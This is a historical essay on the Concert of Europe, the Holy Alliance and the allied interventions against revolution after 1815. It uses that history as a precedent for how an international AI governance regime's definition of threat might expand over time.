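# The Concert of Europe, the Holy Alliance and intervention against revolution as a precedent for an international AI regime

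## The peace settlement of 1815 and the powers that guarded it

After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, the great powers settled European questions by consulting one another, a practice known as the Concert of Europe. These powers were Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia, joined by France in 1818. The first four had fought France together and kept their alliance after the war in case France became dangerous again. By 1820 Austria, Prussia and Russia (the "eastern powers") had gone beyond this purpose and claimed a right to act against revolution in any European state. Armies entered Naples and Piedmont in 1821, and a French army entered Spain in 1823, to put down revolutions that had forced constitutions on kings.

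So an alliance against one danger came to police others. Some people now want an AI regime, meaning an international agreement or body with power to limit AI development and to act against those who break the limits. Its members would have to keep deciding what counts as dangerous as the technology changed, and they might stretch the definition as the allies did.

### What the wars had done

France went to war with its neighbours in 1792, three years into its revolution, and fought with only short breaks until 1815. *From Victory to Peace* (Wirtschafter, 2021), a history of Russian diplomacy after Napoleon, describes one coalition after another forming against France and collapsing, often because a defeated member made a separate peace to save territory. Russia did so when its emperor, Alexander I, became Napoleon's ally after losing to him at Austerlitz in 1805 and at Friedland in 1807.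 Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812 with 368,000 infantry and 80,000 cavalry. About 108,000 men from the two sides were killed or wounded in three days at the battle of Borodino, on the road to Moscow. Napoleon left Moscow that autumn with roughly 100,000 men, of whom some 40,000 got out of Russia.

The allies took Paris in March 1814, sent Napoleon to the island of Elba and gave the throne to Louis XVIII, brother of the king whom the revolutionaries had guillotined. Their terms were mild. France kept its borders of 1792 and a little more, paid no reparations and could have an army of any size. Within a year Napoleon was back in Paris and Louis had fled to Belgium. The allies finally beat Napoleon at Waterloo on 18 June 1815, and this time their terms were harsher. France had to return to its borders of 1790, pay 700 million francs and accept an allied army in the north for up to five years.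 Much of what the allies did later is hard to understand without knowing that they had tried a generous peace first and it had failed within months.

Lascurettes (2017), in *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today*, identifies two connected fears among the peacemakers: that a single power might again come close to ruling the continent, and that a revolution might again turn into a war of conquest. Revolution and conquest had come together in France, but a revolution in Naples or Spain might not lead to conquest.

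### What the powers settled at Vienna

The Congress of Vienna met from September 1814 to redraw the map of Europe, and continued its work after Napoleon escaped from exile. Its Final Act is dated 9 June 1815, nine days before Waterloo. The Austrian Commission for UNESCO's *Final Document of the Congress of Vienna 1815* lists the signing powers as Austria, Britain, France, Portugal, Prussia, Russia, Spain and Sweden.

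Most of the 121 articles deal with land, sometimes village by village. One clause of the *Final Act of the Congress of Vienna/General Treaty (1815)*, as translated in "The World and Japan" Database, keeps Prussia's frontier at least a thousand Rhenish yards from the Meuse. Among the larger changes, Russia took most of the Duchy of Warsaw, the Polish state of Napoleon's time, and Alexander became king of Poland. Prussia got Posen, about half of Saxony and much of the left bank of the Rhine. Austria got Venice and Lombardy, which made it the strongest power in Italy. Thirty-nine German states, including Austria and Prussia, formed a German Confederation and promised to defend one another's territory. The Dutch and Belgian provinces became one kingdom on France's northern border.

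Two Italian arrangements mattered later. The King of Sardinia, whose mainland territory was Piedmont, gained Genoa. In article 104, the powers restored Ferdinand IV to the throne of Naples and recognised him as King of the Two Sicilies. That article is one sentence long and contains nothing on how Ferdinand should govern or what anyone should do if his subjects made him govern differently.

The peacemakers were divided over territory. Alexander wanted Poland and Prussia wanted the whole of Saxony, so on 3 January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed a secret defensive alliance against Russia and Prussia. The powers reached a compromise in February, and their attention then turned to Napoleon, who had returned from exile.

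### The statesmen

Prince Klemens von Metternich was Austria's foreign minister. Austria was weaker than Britain or Russia, but it lay in the middle of Europe, between the German states and the restless Italian ones, and Metternich made up some of the difference through skill. He was more determined to stop revolution than any of the other men who built the settlement, and he stayed in office until the revolution of 1848 drove him out of Vienna.

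Viscount Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, wanted the powers to go on meeting after the war. In 1813 he had revived a British state paper of 1805 that proposed a treaty among the main powers to recognise and protect one another's possessions. Unlike his colleagues in the east, he had to answer to a parliament and a public. Many in Britain hated him for his association with foreign statesmen, and after he killed himself in the summer of 1822, onlookers hissed at his coffin.

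Historians disagree about how erratic Alexander I, who ruled Russia from 1801 to 1825, was. Lascurettes calls him eccentric and unpredictable. Wirtschafter, working from Russian archives, rejects this view and finds that he kept fairly steadily to the treaties and acted with his allies. There is evidence for both views. Alexander was an absolute monarch who kept serfdom, but he favoured a constitution for France and gave one to Poland. He began reading the Bible daily during the invasion of 1812, and he believed that God had used him to save Europe.

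Count Ioannis Kapodistrias shared Russia's foreign ministry with Count Karl Nesselrode. Kapodistrias was a Greek from Corfu who had studied at Padua and served in the government of the Ionian Islands while they were under Russian protection. After Alexander handed the islands to France in 1807, Kapodistrias entered Russian service.

### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

Writers often conflate the Final Act, the Quadruple Alliance, the Holy Alliance and the Concert of Europe, which all date from these years but had different members and very different obligations.

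The eight signatories of the Vienna Final Act, and the states that later acceded to it, accepted a map and a list of rulers. It is less clear whether they also promised to defend that map. Wirtschafter argues that the Act contained an implicit guarantee because the powers had tied many separate bargains into one package. Such a guarantee was open to interpretation, so a government that wanted to send troops could read a duty into the Act, while one that did not could treat it as only a record of who held which territory.

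The Quadruple Alliance was a narrow military treaty. Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia signed it on 20 November 1815, renewing for twenty years the alliance they had made at Chaumont in the last months of the war. Its casus foederis, the event that would oblige the allies to act, was a French attack or the return of Napoleon or one of his family to the French throne. In much looser terms, the four powers also agreed to meet regularly to discuss their common interests and the peace of Europe.

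The Holy Alliance was a religious declaration drawn up by Alexander. He, Francis I of Austria and Frederick William III of Prussia signed it in Paris on 26 September 1815 (14 September in the Russian calendar). The Napoleon Series' *The Holy Alliance Treaty* gives the full text in English. In the preamble, the three monarchs resolve to take the precepts of "Justice, Christian Charity, and Peace" as their only guide, both in ruling their own states and in dealing with others. In article I, they promise to remain united as brothers, to help each other "on all occasions and in all places", and to lead their subjects and armies as fathers lead families. In article II, they say Providence has appointed them to govern three branches of one Christian nation, which has no true sovereign but God, and they urge their peoples to grow stronger in their religious duties. In article III, they invite any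 power that will avow the same principles to join.

Nearly every ruler in Europe joined the Holy Alliance, including Louis XVIII. Britain's prince regent approved of its principles but declined because the constitution did not allow him to join. Pope Pius VII also refused. Wirtschafter writes that he thought the text contrary to Catholic dogma, while The Napoleon Series says he would not negotiate with Protestant monarchs. The Ottoman sultan stayed out as well. Castlereagh called the document "a piece of sublime mysticism and nonsense", and Metternich's opinion of it was only slightly higher.

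They had a point about the declaration's wording, which names no enemy, sets no troop numbers and does not define what event would oblige the allies to act. It does not mention revolution or lay down what kind of constitution a state may have. In the spring of 1816 Alexander told his ambassadors that the alliance had nothing to do with conquest and that nobody could achieve its goals by military force. But the declaration also promised help on all occasions and in all places, without limit, and Metternich, as Lascurettes notes, later used it to justify intervention, that is, using pressure or force to change or restore another state's internal government. "Holy Alliance" then became a name for the eastern powers acting together against revolution. Most people have used the name in that sense since, though it has rather little to do with what most of the rulers who joined thought they were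 joining.

Lascurettes defines the Concert of Europe as an agreement among the leading statesmen of the great powers to keep to certain principles in their dealings with one another, and to enforce them. Nobody ever signed it, it had no permanent staff and almost no written procedure, and some scholars doubt that it amounted to more than talk. Lascurettes thinks it did, and reduces it to four principles: the great powers had a special standing above other states; they would change the political map only together; they would meet when trouble arose; and they would favour only conservative governments that had not come out of a revolution.

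The later interventions depend on that preference for conservative governments, which Lascurettes concedes is harder to find in the treaties than the rest. Wirtschafter's Russian evidence counts against it. Alexander's diplomats held that a government had to be legitimate but need not be purely monarchical, and that its constitution could change if the change was legal and nonviolent. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Power Politics Between Cooperation, Intervention, Multilateral Alliances and Peacekeeping* gives what is probably the safest reading, that the allies had agreed on the goal of peace and tranquillity but had not specified how to reach it when a revolution broke out.

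### The main dates

The four congresses after Vienna took place within a little over four years. Their records in the digital archive ARCHE (2019) run from 29 September 1818 to 14 December 1822.

| Year | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1815 | Peace settlement | Eight powers sign the Vienna Final Act (9 June), three monarchs the Holy Alliance (26 September), four powers the Quadruple Alliance (20 November) |
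| 1818 | Congress of Aix-la-Chapelle (Aachen) | The four allies end the occupation of France and bring it into their meetings |
| 1820 | Congress of Troppau (Opava) | After a revolution in Naples, the eastern powers claim a right to act against revolution in any European state |
| 1821 | Congress of Laibach (Ljubljana) | The eastern powers back an Austrian army, which restores the old regime in Naples; Austrian troops also enter Piedmont |
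| 1822 | Congress of Verona | The powers debate the revolution in Spain; Britain will not join in action against it |
| 1823 | Invasion of Spain | A French army ends constitutional government there |

### Two ways a definition of threat can grow

A regime's definition of threat is the set of events or activities that its members treat as entitling them to act. This definition depends as much on what members do as on what they have written down, so it can expand without any change to the treaty's text.

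Widened reach means covering more activities because the original danger can now arise from them. Suppose a landlord bans candles on the stairs after a fire. Years later, tenants start charging electric scooters there, a battery burns, and the landlord bans scooters too. The landlord is still trying to prevent fires. Widened purpose means adding dangers that the regime was not set up to prevent, as when the landlord starts using the fire inspections to catch tenants who keep dogs. The tenants may have good reason to accept the scooter ban and still object that they never agreed to inspections for dogs.

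Real cases are often less clear, because the people who extend a limit also get to explain why. A landlord who clears prams off the stairs can say that they block the way out in a fire. That may be the reason, or the landlord may just dislike prams. An AI regime would face the same problem whenever its members extended a limit to a new kind of research and described that research as the old danger in a new form.

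The eastern powers presented the revolution in Naples as the same danger they had fought in France. If they were right, they had extended their alliance to another place without changing its purpose. But they had widened its purpose if they were objecting to constitutions as such, or to a threat to Austria's hold on Italy. Which of these they did depends on what the allies had agreed to guard against in 1815, and they may never have agreed on that. Lascurettes thinks that Castlereagh and Metternich each probably left the peace talks believing that his own interpretation had won.

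## What the allies first agreed to treat as a threat

The Quadruple Alliance is the best evidence of what the great powers regarded as a threat in 1815, because it specified when they had to go to war. Its casus foederis, or trigger for action, covered three events concerning France. Two were plain matters of fact, and the third, revolution, was much vaguer.

### The treaty, article by article

In the preamble, the four powers say that the peace of Europe depends on the authority of the French king, Louis XVIII, and on the Constitutional Charter, the constitution he had granted in 1814. So they did not object to constitutions as such, at least when a king had granted one. In Article I they promise to uphold the peace treaty they had signed with France the same day.

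Article II begins with the clearest trigger. The powers had excluded Napoleon and his family from ruling France for ever, and they promised to enforce this, if necessary "with the whole of their Forces". (When Napoleon's nephew did take power, as president in 1848 and as emperor in 1852, every power in Europe recognised him.)

In the next part of the article, as printed in The Gazette, the British government's official newspaper, the allies fear that revolutionary principles might "under other forms, convulse France, and thereby endanger the repose of other States". If that happened, they would "concert amongst themselves, and with His Most Christian Majesty", the king of France, whatever measures they judged necessary. To concert measures was to work them out together. A revolution in Paris therefore obliged the allies to confer with each other and with the king it threatened, but they did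 not have to send troops until they had agreed that the danger was real.

Article III covers an attack, or the threat of one, on the allied army occupying northern France. If this leads to war, each power must send 60,000 men "without delay", on top of the troops already there. Article IV commits the powers to send more if these prove too few, and to dictate the peace terms together. Article V keeps their obligations in force after the occupation ends.

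| Event in France | What the allies had to do |
|---|---|
| A Bonaparte takes power | Remove him, with all their forces if necessary |
| The French attack or threaten the occupying army, and war follows | Send 60,000 men each at once |
| A revolution endangers other states | Agree on measures with one another and with the French king |

### How Article VI lost its purpose

The treaty's sentence on revolution was weaker than Alexander's first draft. According to Phillips's *The Confederation of Europe* (1914), that draft claimed a right for united Europe to watch over France's internal affairs and provided for armed intervention against "revolutionary madness". Castlereagh objected that this would make the allies umpires in every French constitutional quarrel without tying their interference closely enough to their own security. He wrote that in his own draft he had tried to "keep the internal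 affairs of France in the background".

Castlereagh also rewrote Article VI. In Alexander's version, the powers would hold regular conferences to give effect to a system of guarantees, meaning promises to defend one another's possessions. Castlereagh removed the guarantees but kept the conferences, which left them without a definite purpose, a result he can hardly have wanted. In the final text, the powers agree to meet "at fixed periods" to discuss their common interests and consider what would be best "for the repose and prosperity of Nations" and for the peace of Europe.

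Article VI does not mention France, and its terms "repose" and "prosperity" can cover almost anything a government does. The article obliged nobody to fight, but it allowed the powers to put any country's troubles on the agenda. British ministers saw it as a convenient way to deal with problems as they arose. Alexander saw it as the beginning of a permanent European system, and Phillips concedes that the wording was loose enough to support his reading.

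### Watching France

The allies involved themselves in French politics without waiting for another revolution. *An Imperial Affair*, a study of the occupation, quotes Metternich on the "double aim" of the 1815 war, which was to bring down Napoleon and to install a government that would guarantee order in France and the rest of Europe. The second aim could require years of involvement. According to *Kongressdiplomatie 1815-1823* (Marcowitz 1997), from the end of 1815 the allied ambassadors in Paris met at least once a week under the Duke of Wellington, who commanded the occupying army, to discuss French affairs and advise the government.

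At first the allies worried most about the king's own supporters. The extreme royalists who dominated the first parliament after Waterloo wanted revenge on their enemies, and the ambassadors feared this would provoke another revolution. They backed the moderate ministers, and Louis eventually dissolved the chamber. This was a sensible enough way to prevent revolution, but it meant the allies were already supervising matters that fell far short of triggering the treaty.

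### The settlement at Aix-la-Chapelle

By 1818 the occupation of France was becoming a danger. The Duke of Richelieu, the French prime minister, argued that the monarchy would never be strong while it seemed to depend on foreign troops. Wellington reported that public feeling was so bitter that he would have to concentrate his scattered troops between the Scheldt and the Meuse if the occupation went on for another two years. When the powers met at Aix-la-Chapelle that autumn, they quickly agreed to leave. Under a convention of 9 October, they would withdraw by 30 November, two years early, and France would pay the 265 million francs it still owed, mostly through the banking houses of Baring and Hope.

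Deciding what to do with France afterwards was harder. France could hardly join an alliance against itself, but if the four powers shut it out, it might form an alliance of its own. Alexander had little faith in the French and said that bad principles had corrupted nine-tenths of them. The British cabinet got around the problem by proposing to admit France only to the meetings held under Article VI. All five great powers would therefore meet under the treaty's vaguest article.

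In a secret protocol of 15 November 1818, which Wirtschafter summarises from the Russian records, the four allies declared that the treaty's old military obligations did not suit present conditions but remained in full force if the casus foederis, the event that triggered them, arose. The allies would then meet to prevent the "deadly consequences" of a revolutionary upheaval in France. Under a separate military protocol, the British would assemble at Brussels, the Prussians at Cologne and the Austrians at Stuttgart within two months, and the Russians at Mainz within three. The allies told Richelieu about the secret protocol in confidence. As Marcowitz puts it, France was now an equal member of the Concert but remained under the surveillance of the Quadruple Alliance.

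The five powers were more reassuring in public. In their declaration of the same day, which Phillips prints in English, they describe their union as having "no other object than the maintenance of peace" and the guarantee of the treaties behind it. They promise to follow the law of nations strictly, and to discuss other governments' affairs when those governments "formally claim their interference". They call the law of nations the only effective guarantee of "the independence of each Government, and the stability of the general association". They do not explain what would happen if independence and stability conflicted, for instance if one state's choices alarmed the rest.

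Castlereagh had worked to limit these commitments. He refused to let the public agreement name a threatened return of revolution as a casus foederis, an event that would oblige the allies to act. The five powers would meet when they all agreed to, not at fixed intervals, and would discuss only matters that arose from the treaties. No power had to promise in advance to attend. Some of his colleagues would have preferred to commit to even less. Lord Bathurst wrote from London that Britain could hardly have accepted Article VI in the circumstances of 1818, and that the powers should not advertise it.

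Smaller states also objected that the four powers had negotiated the end of the occupation without them, although they had been parties to the peace with France. Hanover proposed that the other states represented at the Paris peace talks should be able to accede to the decision before the great powers published it. The four refused. Hanover's minister in London had formally protested to the British government, arguing that the smaller powers had a right to vote on the question and warning of the jealousy and opposition that "the powerful tribunal of the great States" would arouse. The protest made no difference, even though Hanover was no enemy of the alliance and its king was also the king of Britain. The episode undermines the claim that the Concert spoke for Europe, since only five governments would decide what threatened the continent.

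### The Russian plan for a general guarantee

Russia instead proposed to address the smaller states' grievance by including them. In a memorandum of 8 October 1818, it suggested keeping the Quadruple Alliance against France and adding a general alliance of all the states that had signed the Vienna and Paris treaties. Members would guarantee both one another's territory and one another's legitimate governments.

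A territorial guarantee commits the members to defending a state's borders. If Austria had annexed Naples, the others would have had to defend Naples. A political guarantee commits them to defending a state's form of government, so if the Neapolitans forced a constitution on their king, the guarantors would have to fight some of the people whose country they had promised to protect.

Wirtschafter traces the plan to a July 1818 report by Kapodistrias, and from there to an earlier paper by Johann Ancillon, a Prussian official. Under Ancillon's principle of "all for one and one for all", a government facing trouble at home could appeal to the other members, who would have to defend it. Rulers could still reform their states, but nobody could impose changes on them from below.

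Kapodistrias argued for this on the grounds that an exclusive alliance of four powers would humiliate the other states, encourage them to form rival alliances and so divide Europe in two. The Russian government also expected rulers who no longer feared revolution to grant their subjects better institutions. Kapodistrias's boldest claim was that revolution and conquest were the same offence. He wrote that revolutionaries were conquerors of legitimate property and power, and that a conquering prince was merely a revolutionary with royal authority. If he was right, an alliance against conquest had always been an alliance against revolution too, and a political guarantee would extend its reach without changing its purpose.

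### The British refusal

Castlereagh and Wellington replied in a memorandum that *Congress of Vienna* reproduces in full. They first politely set aside the Holy Alliance as a matter of "political conscience", too solemn to mix with ordinary diplomatic obligations. They then went through the treaties to establish what Britain had signed. The Vienna and Paris settlements were mostly about territory and contained no general guarantee. If one state broke them, the others could respond but did not have to. The Quadruple Alliance was a true alliance, with a stated force and a definite object, which was to protect Europe against the power of France.

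On this reading, the allies were entitled to act on a change of government in France only if they judged that it endangered them. The memorandum also rejects the compromise of tolerating legal changes and resisting illegal ones, a distinction that Alexander's diplomats favoured. It argues that foreign governments could not safely judge "what is legal in another State", or how much intrigue or violence would make a change illegal.

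Britain objected to a political guarantee on principle as well as on the text. It argued that a promise to protect every government would be fair only if some higher authority could also make every government behave justly. Until such an authority existed, the allies' armies would be "prostituted to the support of established power", however badly rulers abused it. Kapodistrias's comparison with conquest does not answer this objection, because it assumes that a ruler's power remains legitimate whatever he does with it.

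Britain also had practical reasons. Parliament wanted peace and low spending, and Britain, as an island, gained little from guaranteeing other countries' land borders. Castlereagh also feared that a general guarantee would give Russia "an almost irresistible claim to march through the territories" of its partners to the far end of Europe.

But the British did not want to confine the alliance to its original task. The memorandum praises the allies for "travelling so far out of the sphere of their immediate and primitive obligations" to mediate quarrels and watch over the peace. Castlereagh was happy for the alliance to take on new work as long as this meant offering help and nobody had promised to use force. This distinction was reasonable, but it depended on every member continuing to recognise it.

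The idea of a guarantee came back in November, when Prussia, nervous about its new Rhineland provinces, proposed one that covered only territory. Austria supported it, and Metternich suggested that Britain could limit itself to moral support. Castlereagh was briefly interested because the arrangement might restrain Russia from attacking Turkey, but he and Wellington then persuaded the others to shelve it. Russia had also reduced its last draft treaty to a defence of borders, which Britain was free to join or not. The congress ended without a guarantee of either kind.

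### The position at the end of 1819

In September 1819 Metternich proposed an allied conference in Paris to watch French politics, which would have revived much of the ambassadors' role during the occupation. The 1818 agreements did not oblige Britain to take part. Article II did not apply because France had not had a revolution, and no government had promised to attend any particular meeting.

At the end of that year, three things counted as a threat under the treaties. The first was a Bonaparte in power in France. The second was a French attack on the peace settlement, now that there was no occupying army to attack. The third was a revolution in France that the allies jointly judged to be a danger to other states. A revolution in Spain or Naples did not count, and neither did a constitution, even one that rebels had forced on a king.

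Some of the wording was still broad enough for the allies to go further. A revolution "under other forms" could be one that looked nothing like the last. "Repose" could mean the absence of war, or that no ruler had cause to feel nervous. Article VI let the powers discuss either kind of repose anywhere in Europe, and the declaration of 1818 allowed a frightened government to ask for their help.

The vaguest word was "endanger", and Britain had interpreted it as broadly as anyone. According to its memorandum, no state had a right to endanger its neighbours by what it did at home, and neighbours who were endangered had a clear right to interfere, provided they used "a sound discretion". That rule applied to every country, with or without a treaty. It left each government to decide how much danger justified interference, and Austria, which had Italian provinces, would not judge the danger from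 Naples as Britain did. Metternich once remarked that Englishmen treated a treaty "like a civil contract". The British representative at Troppau was still doing so in December 1820. Mächtekongresse's *Troppau Prot 7* records that he praised the other courts for not attempting a "strained or exaggerated construction" of the treaties.

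## Why revolution anywhere came to look dangerous everywhere

No treaty obliged the allies to act against a revolution in Spain or Naples, but by the end of 1820 the eastern powers saw a revolution in either place as a danger to them all, because they believed that revolutions spread. They usually compared revolution to a disease. Belousov and Abdullaev's *Mito de la conspiración paneuropea*, a study of Russian official thinking in the 1820s, quotes Karl Pozzo di Borgo, Alexander's minister in Paris, who called Spain a "fatal example" and feared that the "plague" would advance from the Pyrenees. Aleksandr Sturdza, who drafted papers for Kapodistrias, wrote of a moral contagion that passed easily between nations now that they had so much contact.

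Middle-aged Europeans had seen ideas and then armies come out of Paris, so their fear that revolution would spread had some basis. But comparing revolution to a plague doesn't explain how it harms neighbouring countries. It can do so in at least four ways, and a remedy for one may be useless against another.

### Four kinds of danger

A revolution can endanger other states in four ways. The most obvious is armed attack, in which a revolutionary government invades its neighbours, as France had done. The second is organised subversion, in which a government or secret society sends money, weapons or instructions to rebels abroad. The third is encouragement by example, in which people see a revolution succeed elsewhere and copy it without any organiser. The fourth is the collapse of a buffer or ally, which deprives a neighbour of soldiers, territory or loyalty it had counted on, even if the new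 government has no hostile aims.

| Danger | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Armed attack | Troops near a border, orders to advance, claims to a neighbour's land |
| Organised subversion | Letters, money or agents that link the organisers to the rebels before the rising |
| Encouragement by example | Rebels who take up a foreign constitution, slogan or method soon after it has succeeded |
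| Collapse of a buffer or ally | A treaty that the new government drops or cannot honour, and a neighbour weaker as a result |

It is easy to prove that one revolution inspired another by example, but hard to blame the first revolutionaries for that. The Spaniards could not stop foreigners from admiring their constitution, and whether the admirers rebelled depended largely on how their own rulers treated them. Subversion is different because particular people carry it out, and others can punish them for it. A government that wants to act abroad therefore has a motive to see subversion even when a foreign revolution has only set an example.

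### Kotzebue's murder and the Carlsbad Decrees

On 23 March 1819 a student named Karl Sand stabbed August von Kotzebue to death in Mannheim. Kotzebue was a conservative playwright and an agent of the Russian legation. Sand belonged to the Burschenschaften, nationalist student fraternities that wanted a united Germany. He stabbed himself after the attack but recovered, and was executed in May 1820. In the summer of 1819 another young man tried to kill Karl von Ibell, a senior official in the duchy of Nassau.

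The murder gave Metternich a welcome opportunity to move against the liberals. From 6 to 31 August he met ministers from about ten German states at the spa town of Carlsbad. According to Milestone Documents' *Carlsbad Decrees*, they could not agree on constitutions, so they dealt only with revolutionary activity. The German Confederation's Diet, its assembly of envoys in Frankfurt, adopted their proposals on 20 September.

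The encyclopedia article *Carlsbad Decrees* sets out the main rules. Every university received a state commissioner to watch over discipline and morals. Governments had to remove any teacher who taught subversive doctrines, and no other university could hire him. Students found guilty of involvement with the fraternities could never hold public office. A censorship board had to approve any book or periodical of less than 320 pages before publication. Longer works were exempt, presumably because fewer people read them. Another law allowed the Confederation to enforce its decisions on individual states.

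The ministers also created a commission of seven members, to meet in the fortress city of Mainz within a fortnight. Its task was to investigate the "origin and manifold ramifications" of revolutionary plots, in the translation in Hanover College's *Carlsbad Resolutions*. According to the same article, "more or less clear evidence is to be had already". So the ministers had decided that the plots existed before the investigators questioned anybody.

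In 1815 the allies had promised to march against a Bonaparte or a French attack. Four years later, at Carlsbad, the German governments acted against professors, students and editors, though nobody there was worried about an invading army. They could still present this as protecting the peace, on the reasoning that a lecture might lead to a murder, a murder to a revolution and a revolution to a war. Each step was possible, but each added guesswork, and a censor could never tell which article would have led to war.

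Some uses of the decrees had little to do with revolution. *Censors, intellectuals, and German civil society, 1815-1848*, a thesis, describes governments that also used censorship to avoid offending more powerful states. The Mainz commission had a broad remit too. One of its volumes, listed in Archivportal-D's *Vorträge und Berichte*, covers meetings of deputies and resistance to the authorities in part of Hesse in 1819.

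Political policing across borders began before the Vienna settlement. Haidinger (2025) finds that after the trials of Austrian Jacobins in the 1790s, the Habsburg police ministry pushed to monitor subversion in Poland, Italy, the German states and the Ottoman Empire. Metternich was extending this Austrian practice to the rest of Germany, but now many governments accepted it as a shared responsibility.

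Russia supported the decrees with reservations, which Wirtschafter describes from the foreign ministry's papers. In December 1819 the ministry warned that the Diet was overriding the independence that the Vienna settlement had given to each German state. Alexander wanted each government to apply the rules in its own way, with moderation. In a second memorandum, which Sturdza helped to write and Alexander sent to Austria and Prussia in February 1820, Russia complained that the press law protected officials from criticism but did nothing for religion. It also argued that secret societies might cause revolutions by spreading impious ideas, even if they gave up politics. Russia therefore wanted milder enforcement than Metternich did but saw a broader threat, because it considered abstract thought a danger to the peace.

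### The murders and revolutions of 1820

In February 1820 a saddler named Louvel killed the Duke of Berry, the nephew of Louis XVIII, outside the Paris opera. Louvel acted alone and wanted to end the Bourbon line. The murder brought the Duke of Richelieu back as prime minister, and the new government restricted press freedom and other civil liberties. On 23 February the London police broke up the Cato Street conspiracy, a plot by radicals to murder the entire British cabinet at dinner. One of the plotters was a police spy who had encouraged the others.

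By then Spain was in revolt. On 1 January 1820, troops at Las Cabezas under Lieutenant Colonel Rafael Riego had refused to sail for South America, where Spain was fighting to keep its colonies. Riego proclaimed the constitution of 1812, which the Cortes, the Spanish parliament, had drawn up during the war against Napoleon. It provided for civil liberties, an independent judiciary and an elected parliament that would share power with the king. Ferdinand VII had abolished it when he returned to Spain in 1814, but he accepted it on 7 March 1820, reportedly because he feared violence.

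On 2 July soldiers mutinied at Nola, near Naples, and the revolt soon reached Avellino, where General Guglielmo Pepe declared his support for the Spanish constitution. King Ferdinand of the Two Sicilies conceded it within days and swore an oath to it on 13 July. Nesselrode, the Russian minister, was surprised by how quickly Ferdinand had given way. On 24 August liberals in Portugal also proclaimed their support for the Spanish constitution.

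A government reading these reports in order could easily believe that someone was organising it all. In under eighteen months there had been two political murders, a plot against a cabinet and three revolutions, and the revolutions shared a constitution.

### Kapodistrias's memorandum

Kapodistrias explained Europe's disorder to Alexander in a memorandum of 11 April 1820, after revolution had succeeded in Spain but before it reached Naples and Portugal. He saw subversive projects in Germany, a weak government in France, quarrels between Belgians and Dutch, and popular unrest in Britain. Only Switzerland seemed tranquil. As Wirtschafter summarises the memorandum, he attributed much of this to a conspiracy secretly organised by men raised in the school of the French Revolution. As evidence, he cited the number of events happening at once, the political condition of Germany and the British government's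 inquiries. He thought it an illusion that the allies had imprisoned revolution with Napoleon on Saint Helena.

Events that happen together may have one organiser, but they may also have similar causes, or the first may have inspired the rest. The memorandum did not rule out these other explanations. It was also a poor guide to what came next, since Kapodistrias judged that the troubles in Italy could be contained less than three months before the mutiny at Nola.

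The memorandum also gave a different and better explanation, that governments had lost their peoples' respect. Kapodistrias wrote that they could recover it only with time, wisdom and moderation. *Причины революций и методы их предотвращения в представлениях И. А. Каподистрии* (Chernov, 2023), a study of his ideas about revolution, treats this as his main point. Chernov cites an earlier paper in which Kapodistrias had warned that Spain was on the edge of revolution. Without appealing to a conspiracy, Kapodistrias blamed Spain's economic troubles, Ferdinand's repression, the colonial revolt and, above all, the attempt to bring back the old system of government.

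Historians disagree about how far Kapodistrias believed in a general revolutionary conspiracy. Belousov and Abdullaev point to his letter to Richelieu of September 1820, in which he claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that clubs in Paris were responsible for the revolt in Spain, and clubs in Madrid for the one in Naples. Chernov replies that the letter mentions only the influence of foreign clubs, not a central committee directing revolutionaries everywhere, and that Kapodistrias was sceptical about a general conspiracy on other occasions. Chernov is probably right about the committee, but the letter still shows that Kapodistrias believed in a good deal of organised subversion across borders.

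### The search for a directing committee

Metternich's theory was simpler and went further. Belousov and Abdullaev trace it to Augustin Barruel, a priest who had blamed the upheavals of the late eighteenth century on secret societies and lodges. In a memorandum known as his "Credo", Metternich described a network headquartered in Paris that drew its members from the middle class, including officials, journalists, lawyers and professors. The Carlsbad Decrees had put much the same people under supervision.

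Alexander came to share this belief. In October 1820 soldiers of the Semenovsky regiment, one of his own guards units, protested against the brutality of their colonel. Alexander decided that someone outside the army had incited them, and he admitted in a letter to his adviser Aleksei Arakcheev that he blamed the secret societies. Kapodistrias later recalled that after the Spanish revolution and the murder of Berry, the emperor suspected everywhere that a Paris committee was involved. Several of Alexander's generals doubted that revolutionaries had caused this protest, although they thought such a thing possible.

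Belousov and Abdullaev call the conspiracy a myth and trace how officials adapted it to new events. After the Semenovsky affair, officials added the claim that the plotters had tricked soldiers into joining. After several assassination attempts, they made the murder of kings a necessary part of the supposed plan. Because the theory could explain a barracks protest in St Petersburg as easily as a revolution in Naples, it was very hard to disprove and gave little help in deciding which disturbances were dangerous.

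Alexander's diplomats may have sincerely believed the theory, but it also helped clear Russia of blame for the Greek revolt. When the Ottoman government accused Russia in 1822 of encouraging the revolt, the diplomats answered that the same sects had been at work in Spain, Portugal and Italy, and wrote of a "vast conspiracy" against thrones.

The Mainz commission was the obvious body to settle the matter, at least for Germany, but it worked slowly. Archivportal-D lists the commission's general report, which covers investigations from 1819 to the end of 1825, under the date 15 October 1827. By then the revolutions in Naples and Spain were long over, so the commission's conclusions could not have justified the allies' response to them.

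German investigators found real secret societies but had trouble finding anyone in charge. One case concerned the Jünglingsbund, or League of Youths, a name given to political agitation among students. In *Acten-Stücke über die unter dem Namen des Männer-Bundes und des Jünglings-Bundes bekannten*, a collection of papers on the affair, Follenberg recalls the sensation over what he calls an "alleged" League of Men, the secret superiors who for a long time appeared to be directing the students.

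The secret societies that governments feared were real. Mark Bulgari, the Russian chargé d'affaires in Madrid, reported in January 1820 that members of secret societies were leading the rebel troops and had many agents in the towns. In Naples the Carbonari, a secret society with many followers in the army, helped to start the revolution. The French Carbonari even had a directing committee in Paris. One of its envoys, a former officer of Napoleon's named François Husson, was for some months at the centre of plots in both France and Spain. But the French Carbonari formed only in 1821, partly on the Neapolitan model, so their committee cannot have directed the revolutions of 1820.

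Conspirators in several countries knew of one another and sometimes worked together. This was organised subversion, and governments were entitled to pursue it. But nobody has shown that one committee planned the revolutions of 1820. The Spanish mutiny, for example, started among troops who did not want to cross the Atlantic, and they did not need anyone in Paris to give them that grievance.

### What did spread

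The case that revolutions encouraged one another by example is much stronger. The Spanish constitution reached Piedmont after Naples and Portugal. Carantoña Álvarez, in *1820, una revolución mediterránea*, reprints the news as Spaniards received it. The garrison of Alessandria proclaimed the constitution on 12 March 1821, the people of Turin followed the next day, and the king of Sardinia abdicated. The report opens with cheers for the Spanish constitution, the liberty of Europe and the heroic people of Piedmont. These cheers do not show that Spain directed the revolt, but they could not have reassured Austria, which held neighbouring Lombardy. *Greece and the liberal revolutions of 1820-1823 in southern Europe* (2021) describes the movements as coming to form a "liberal international".

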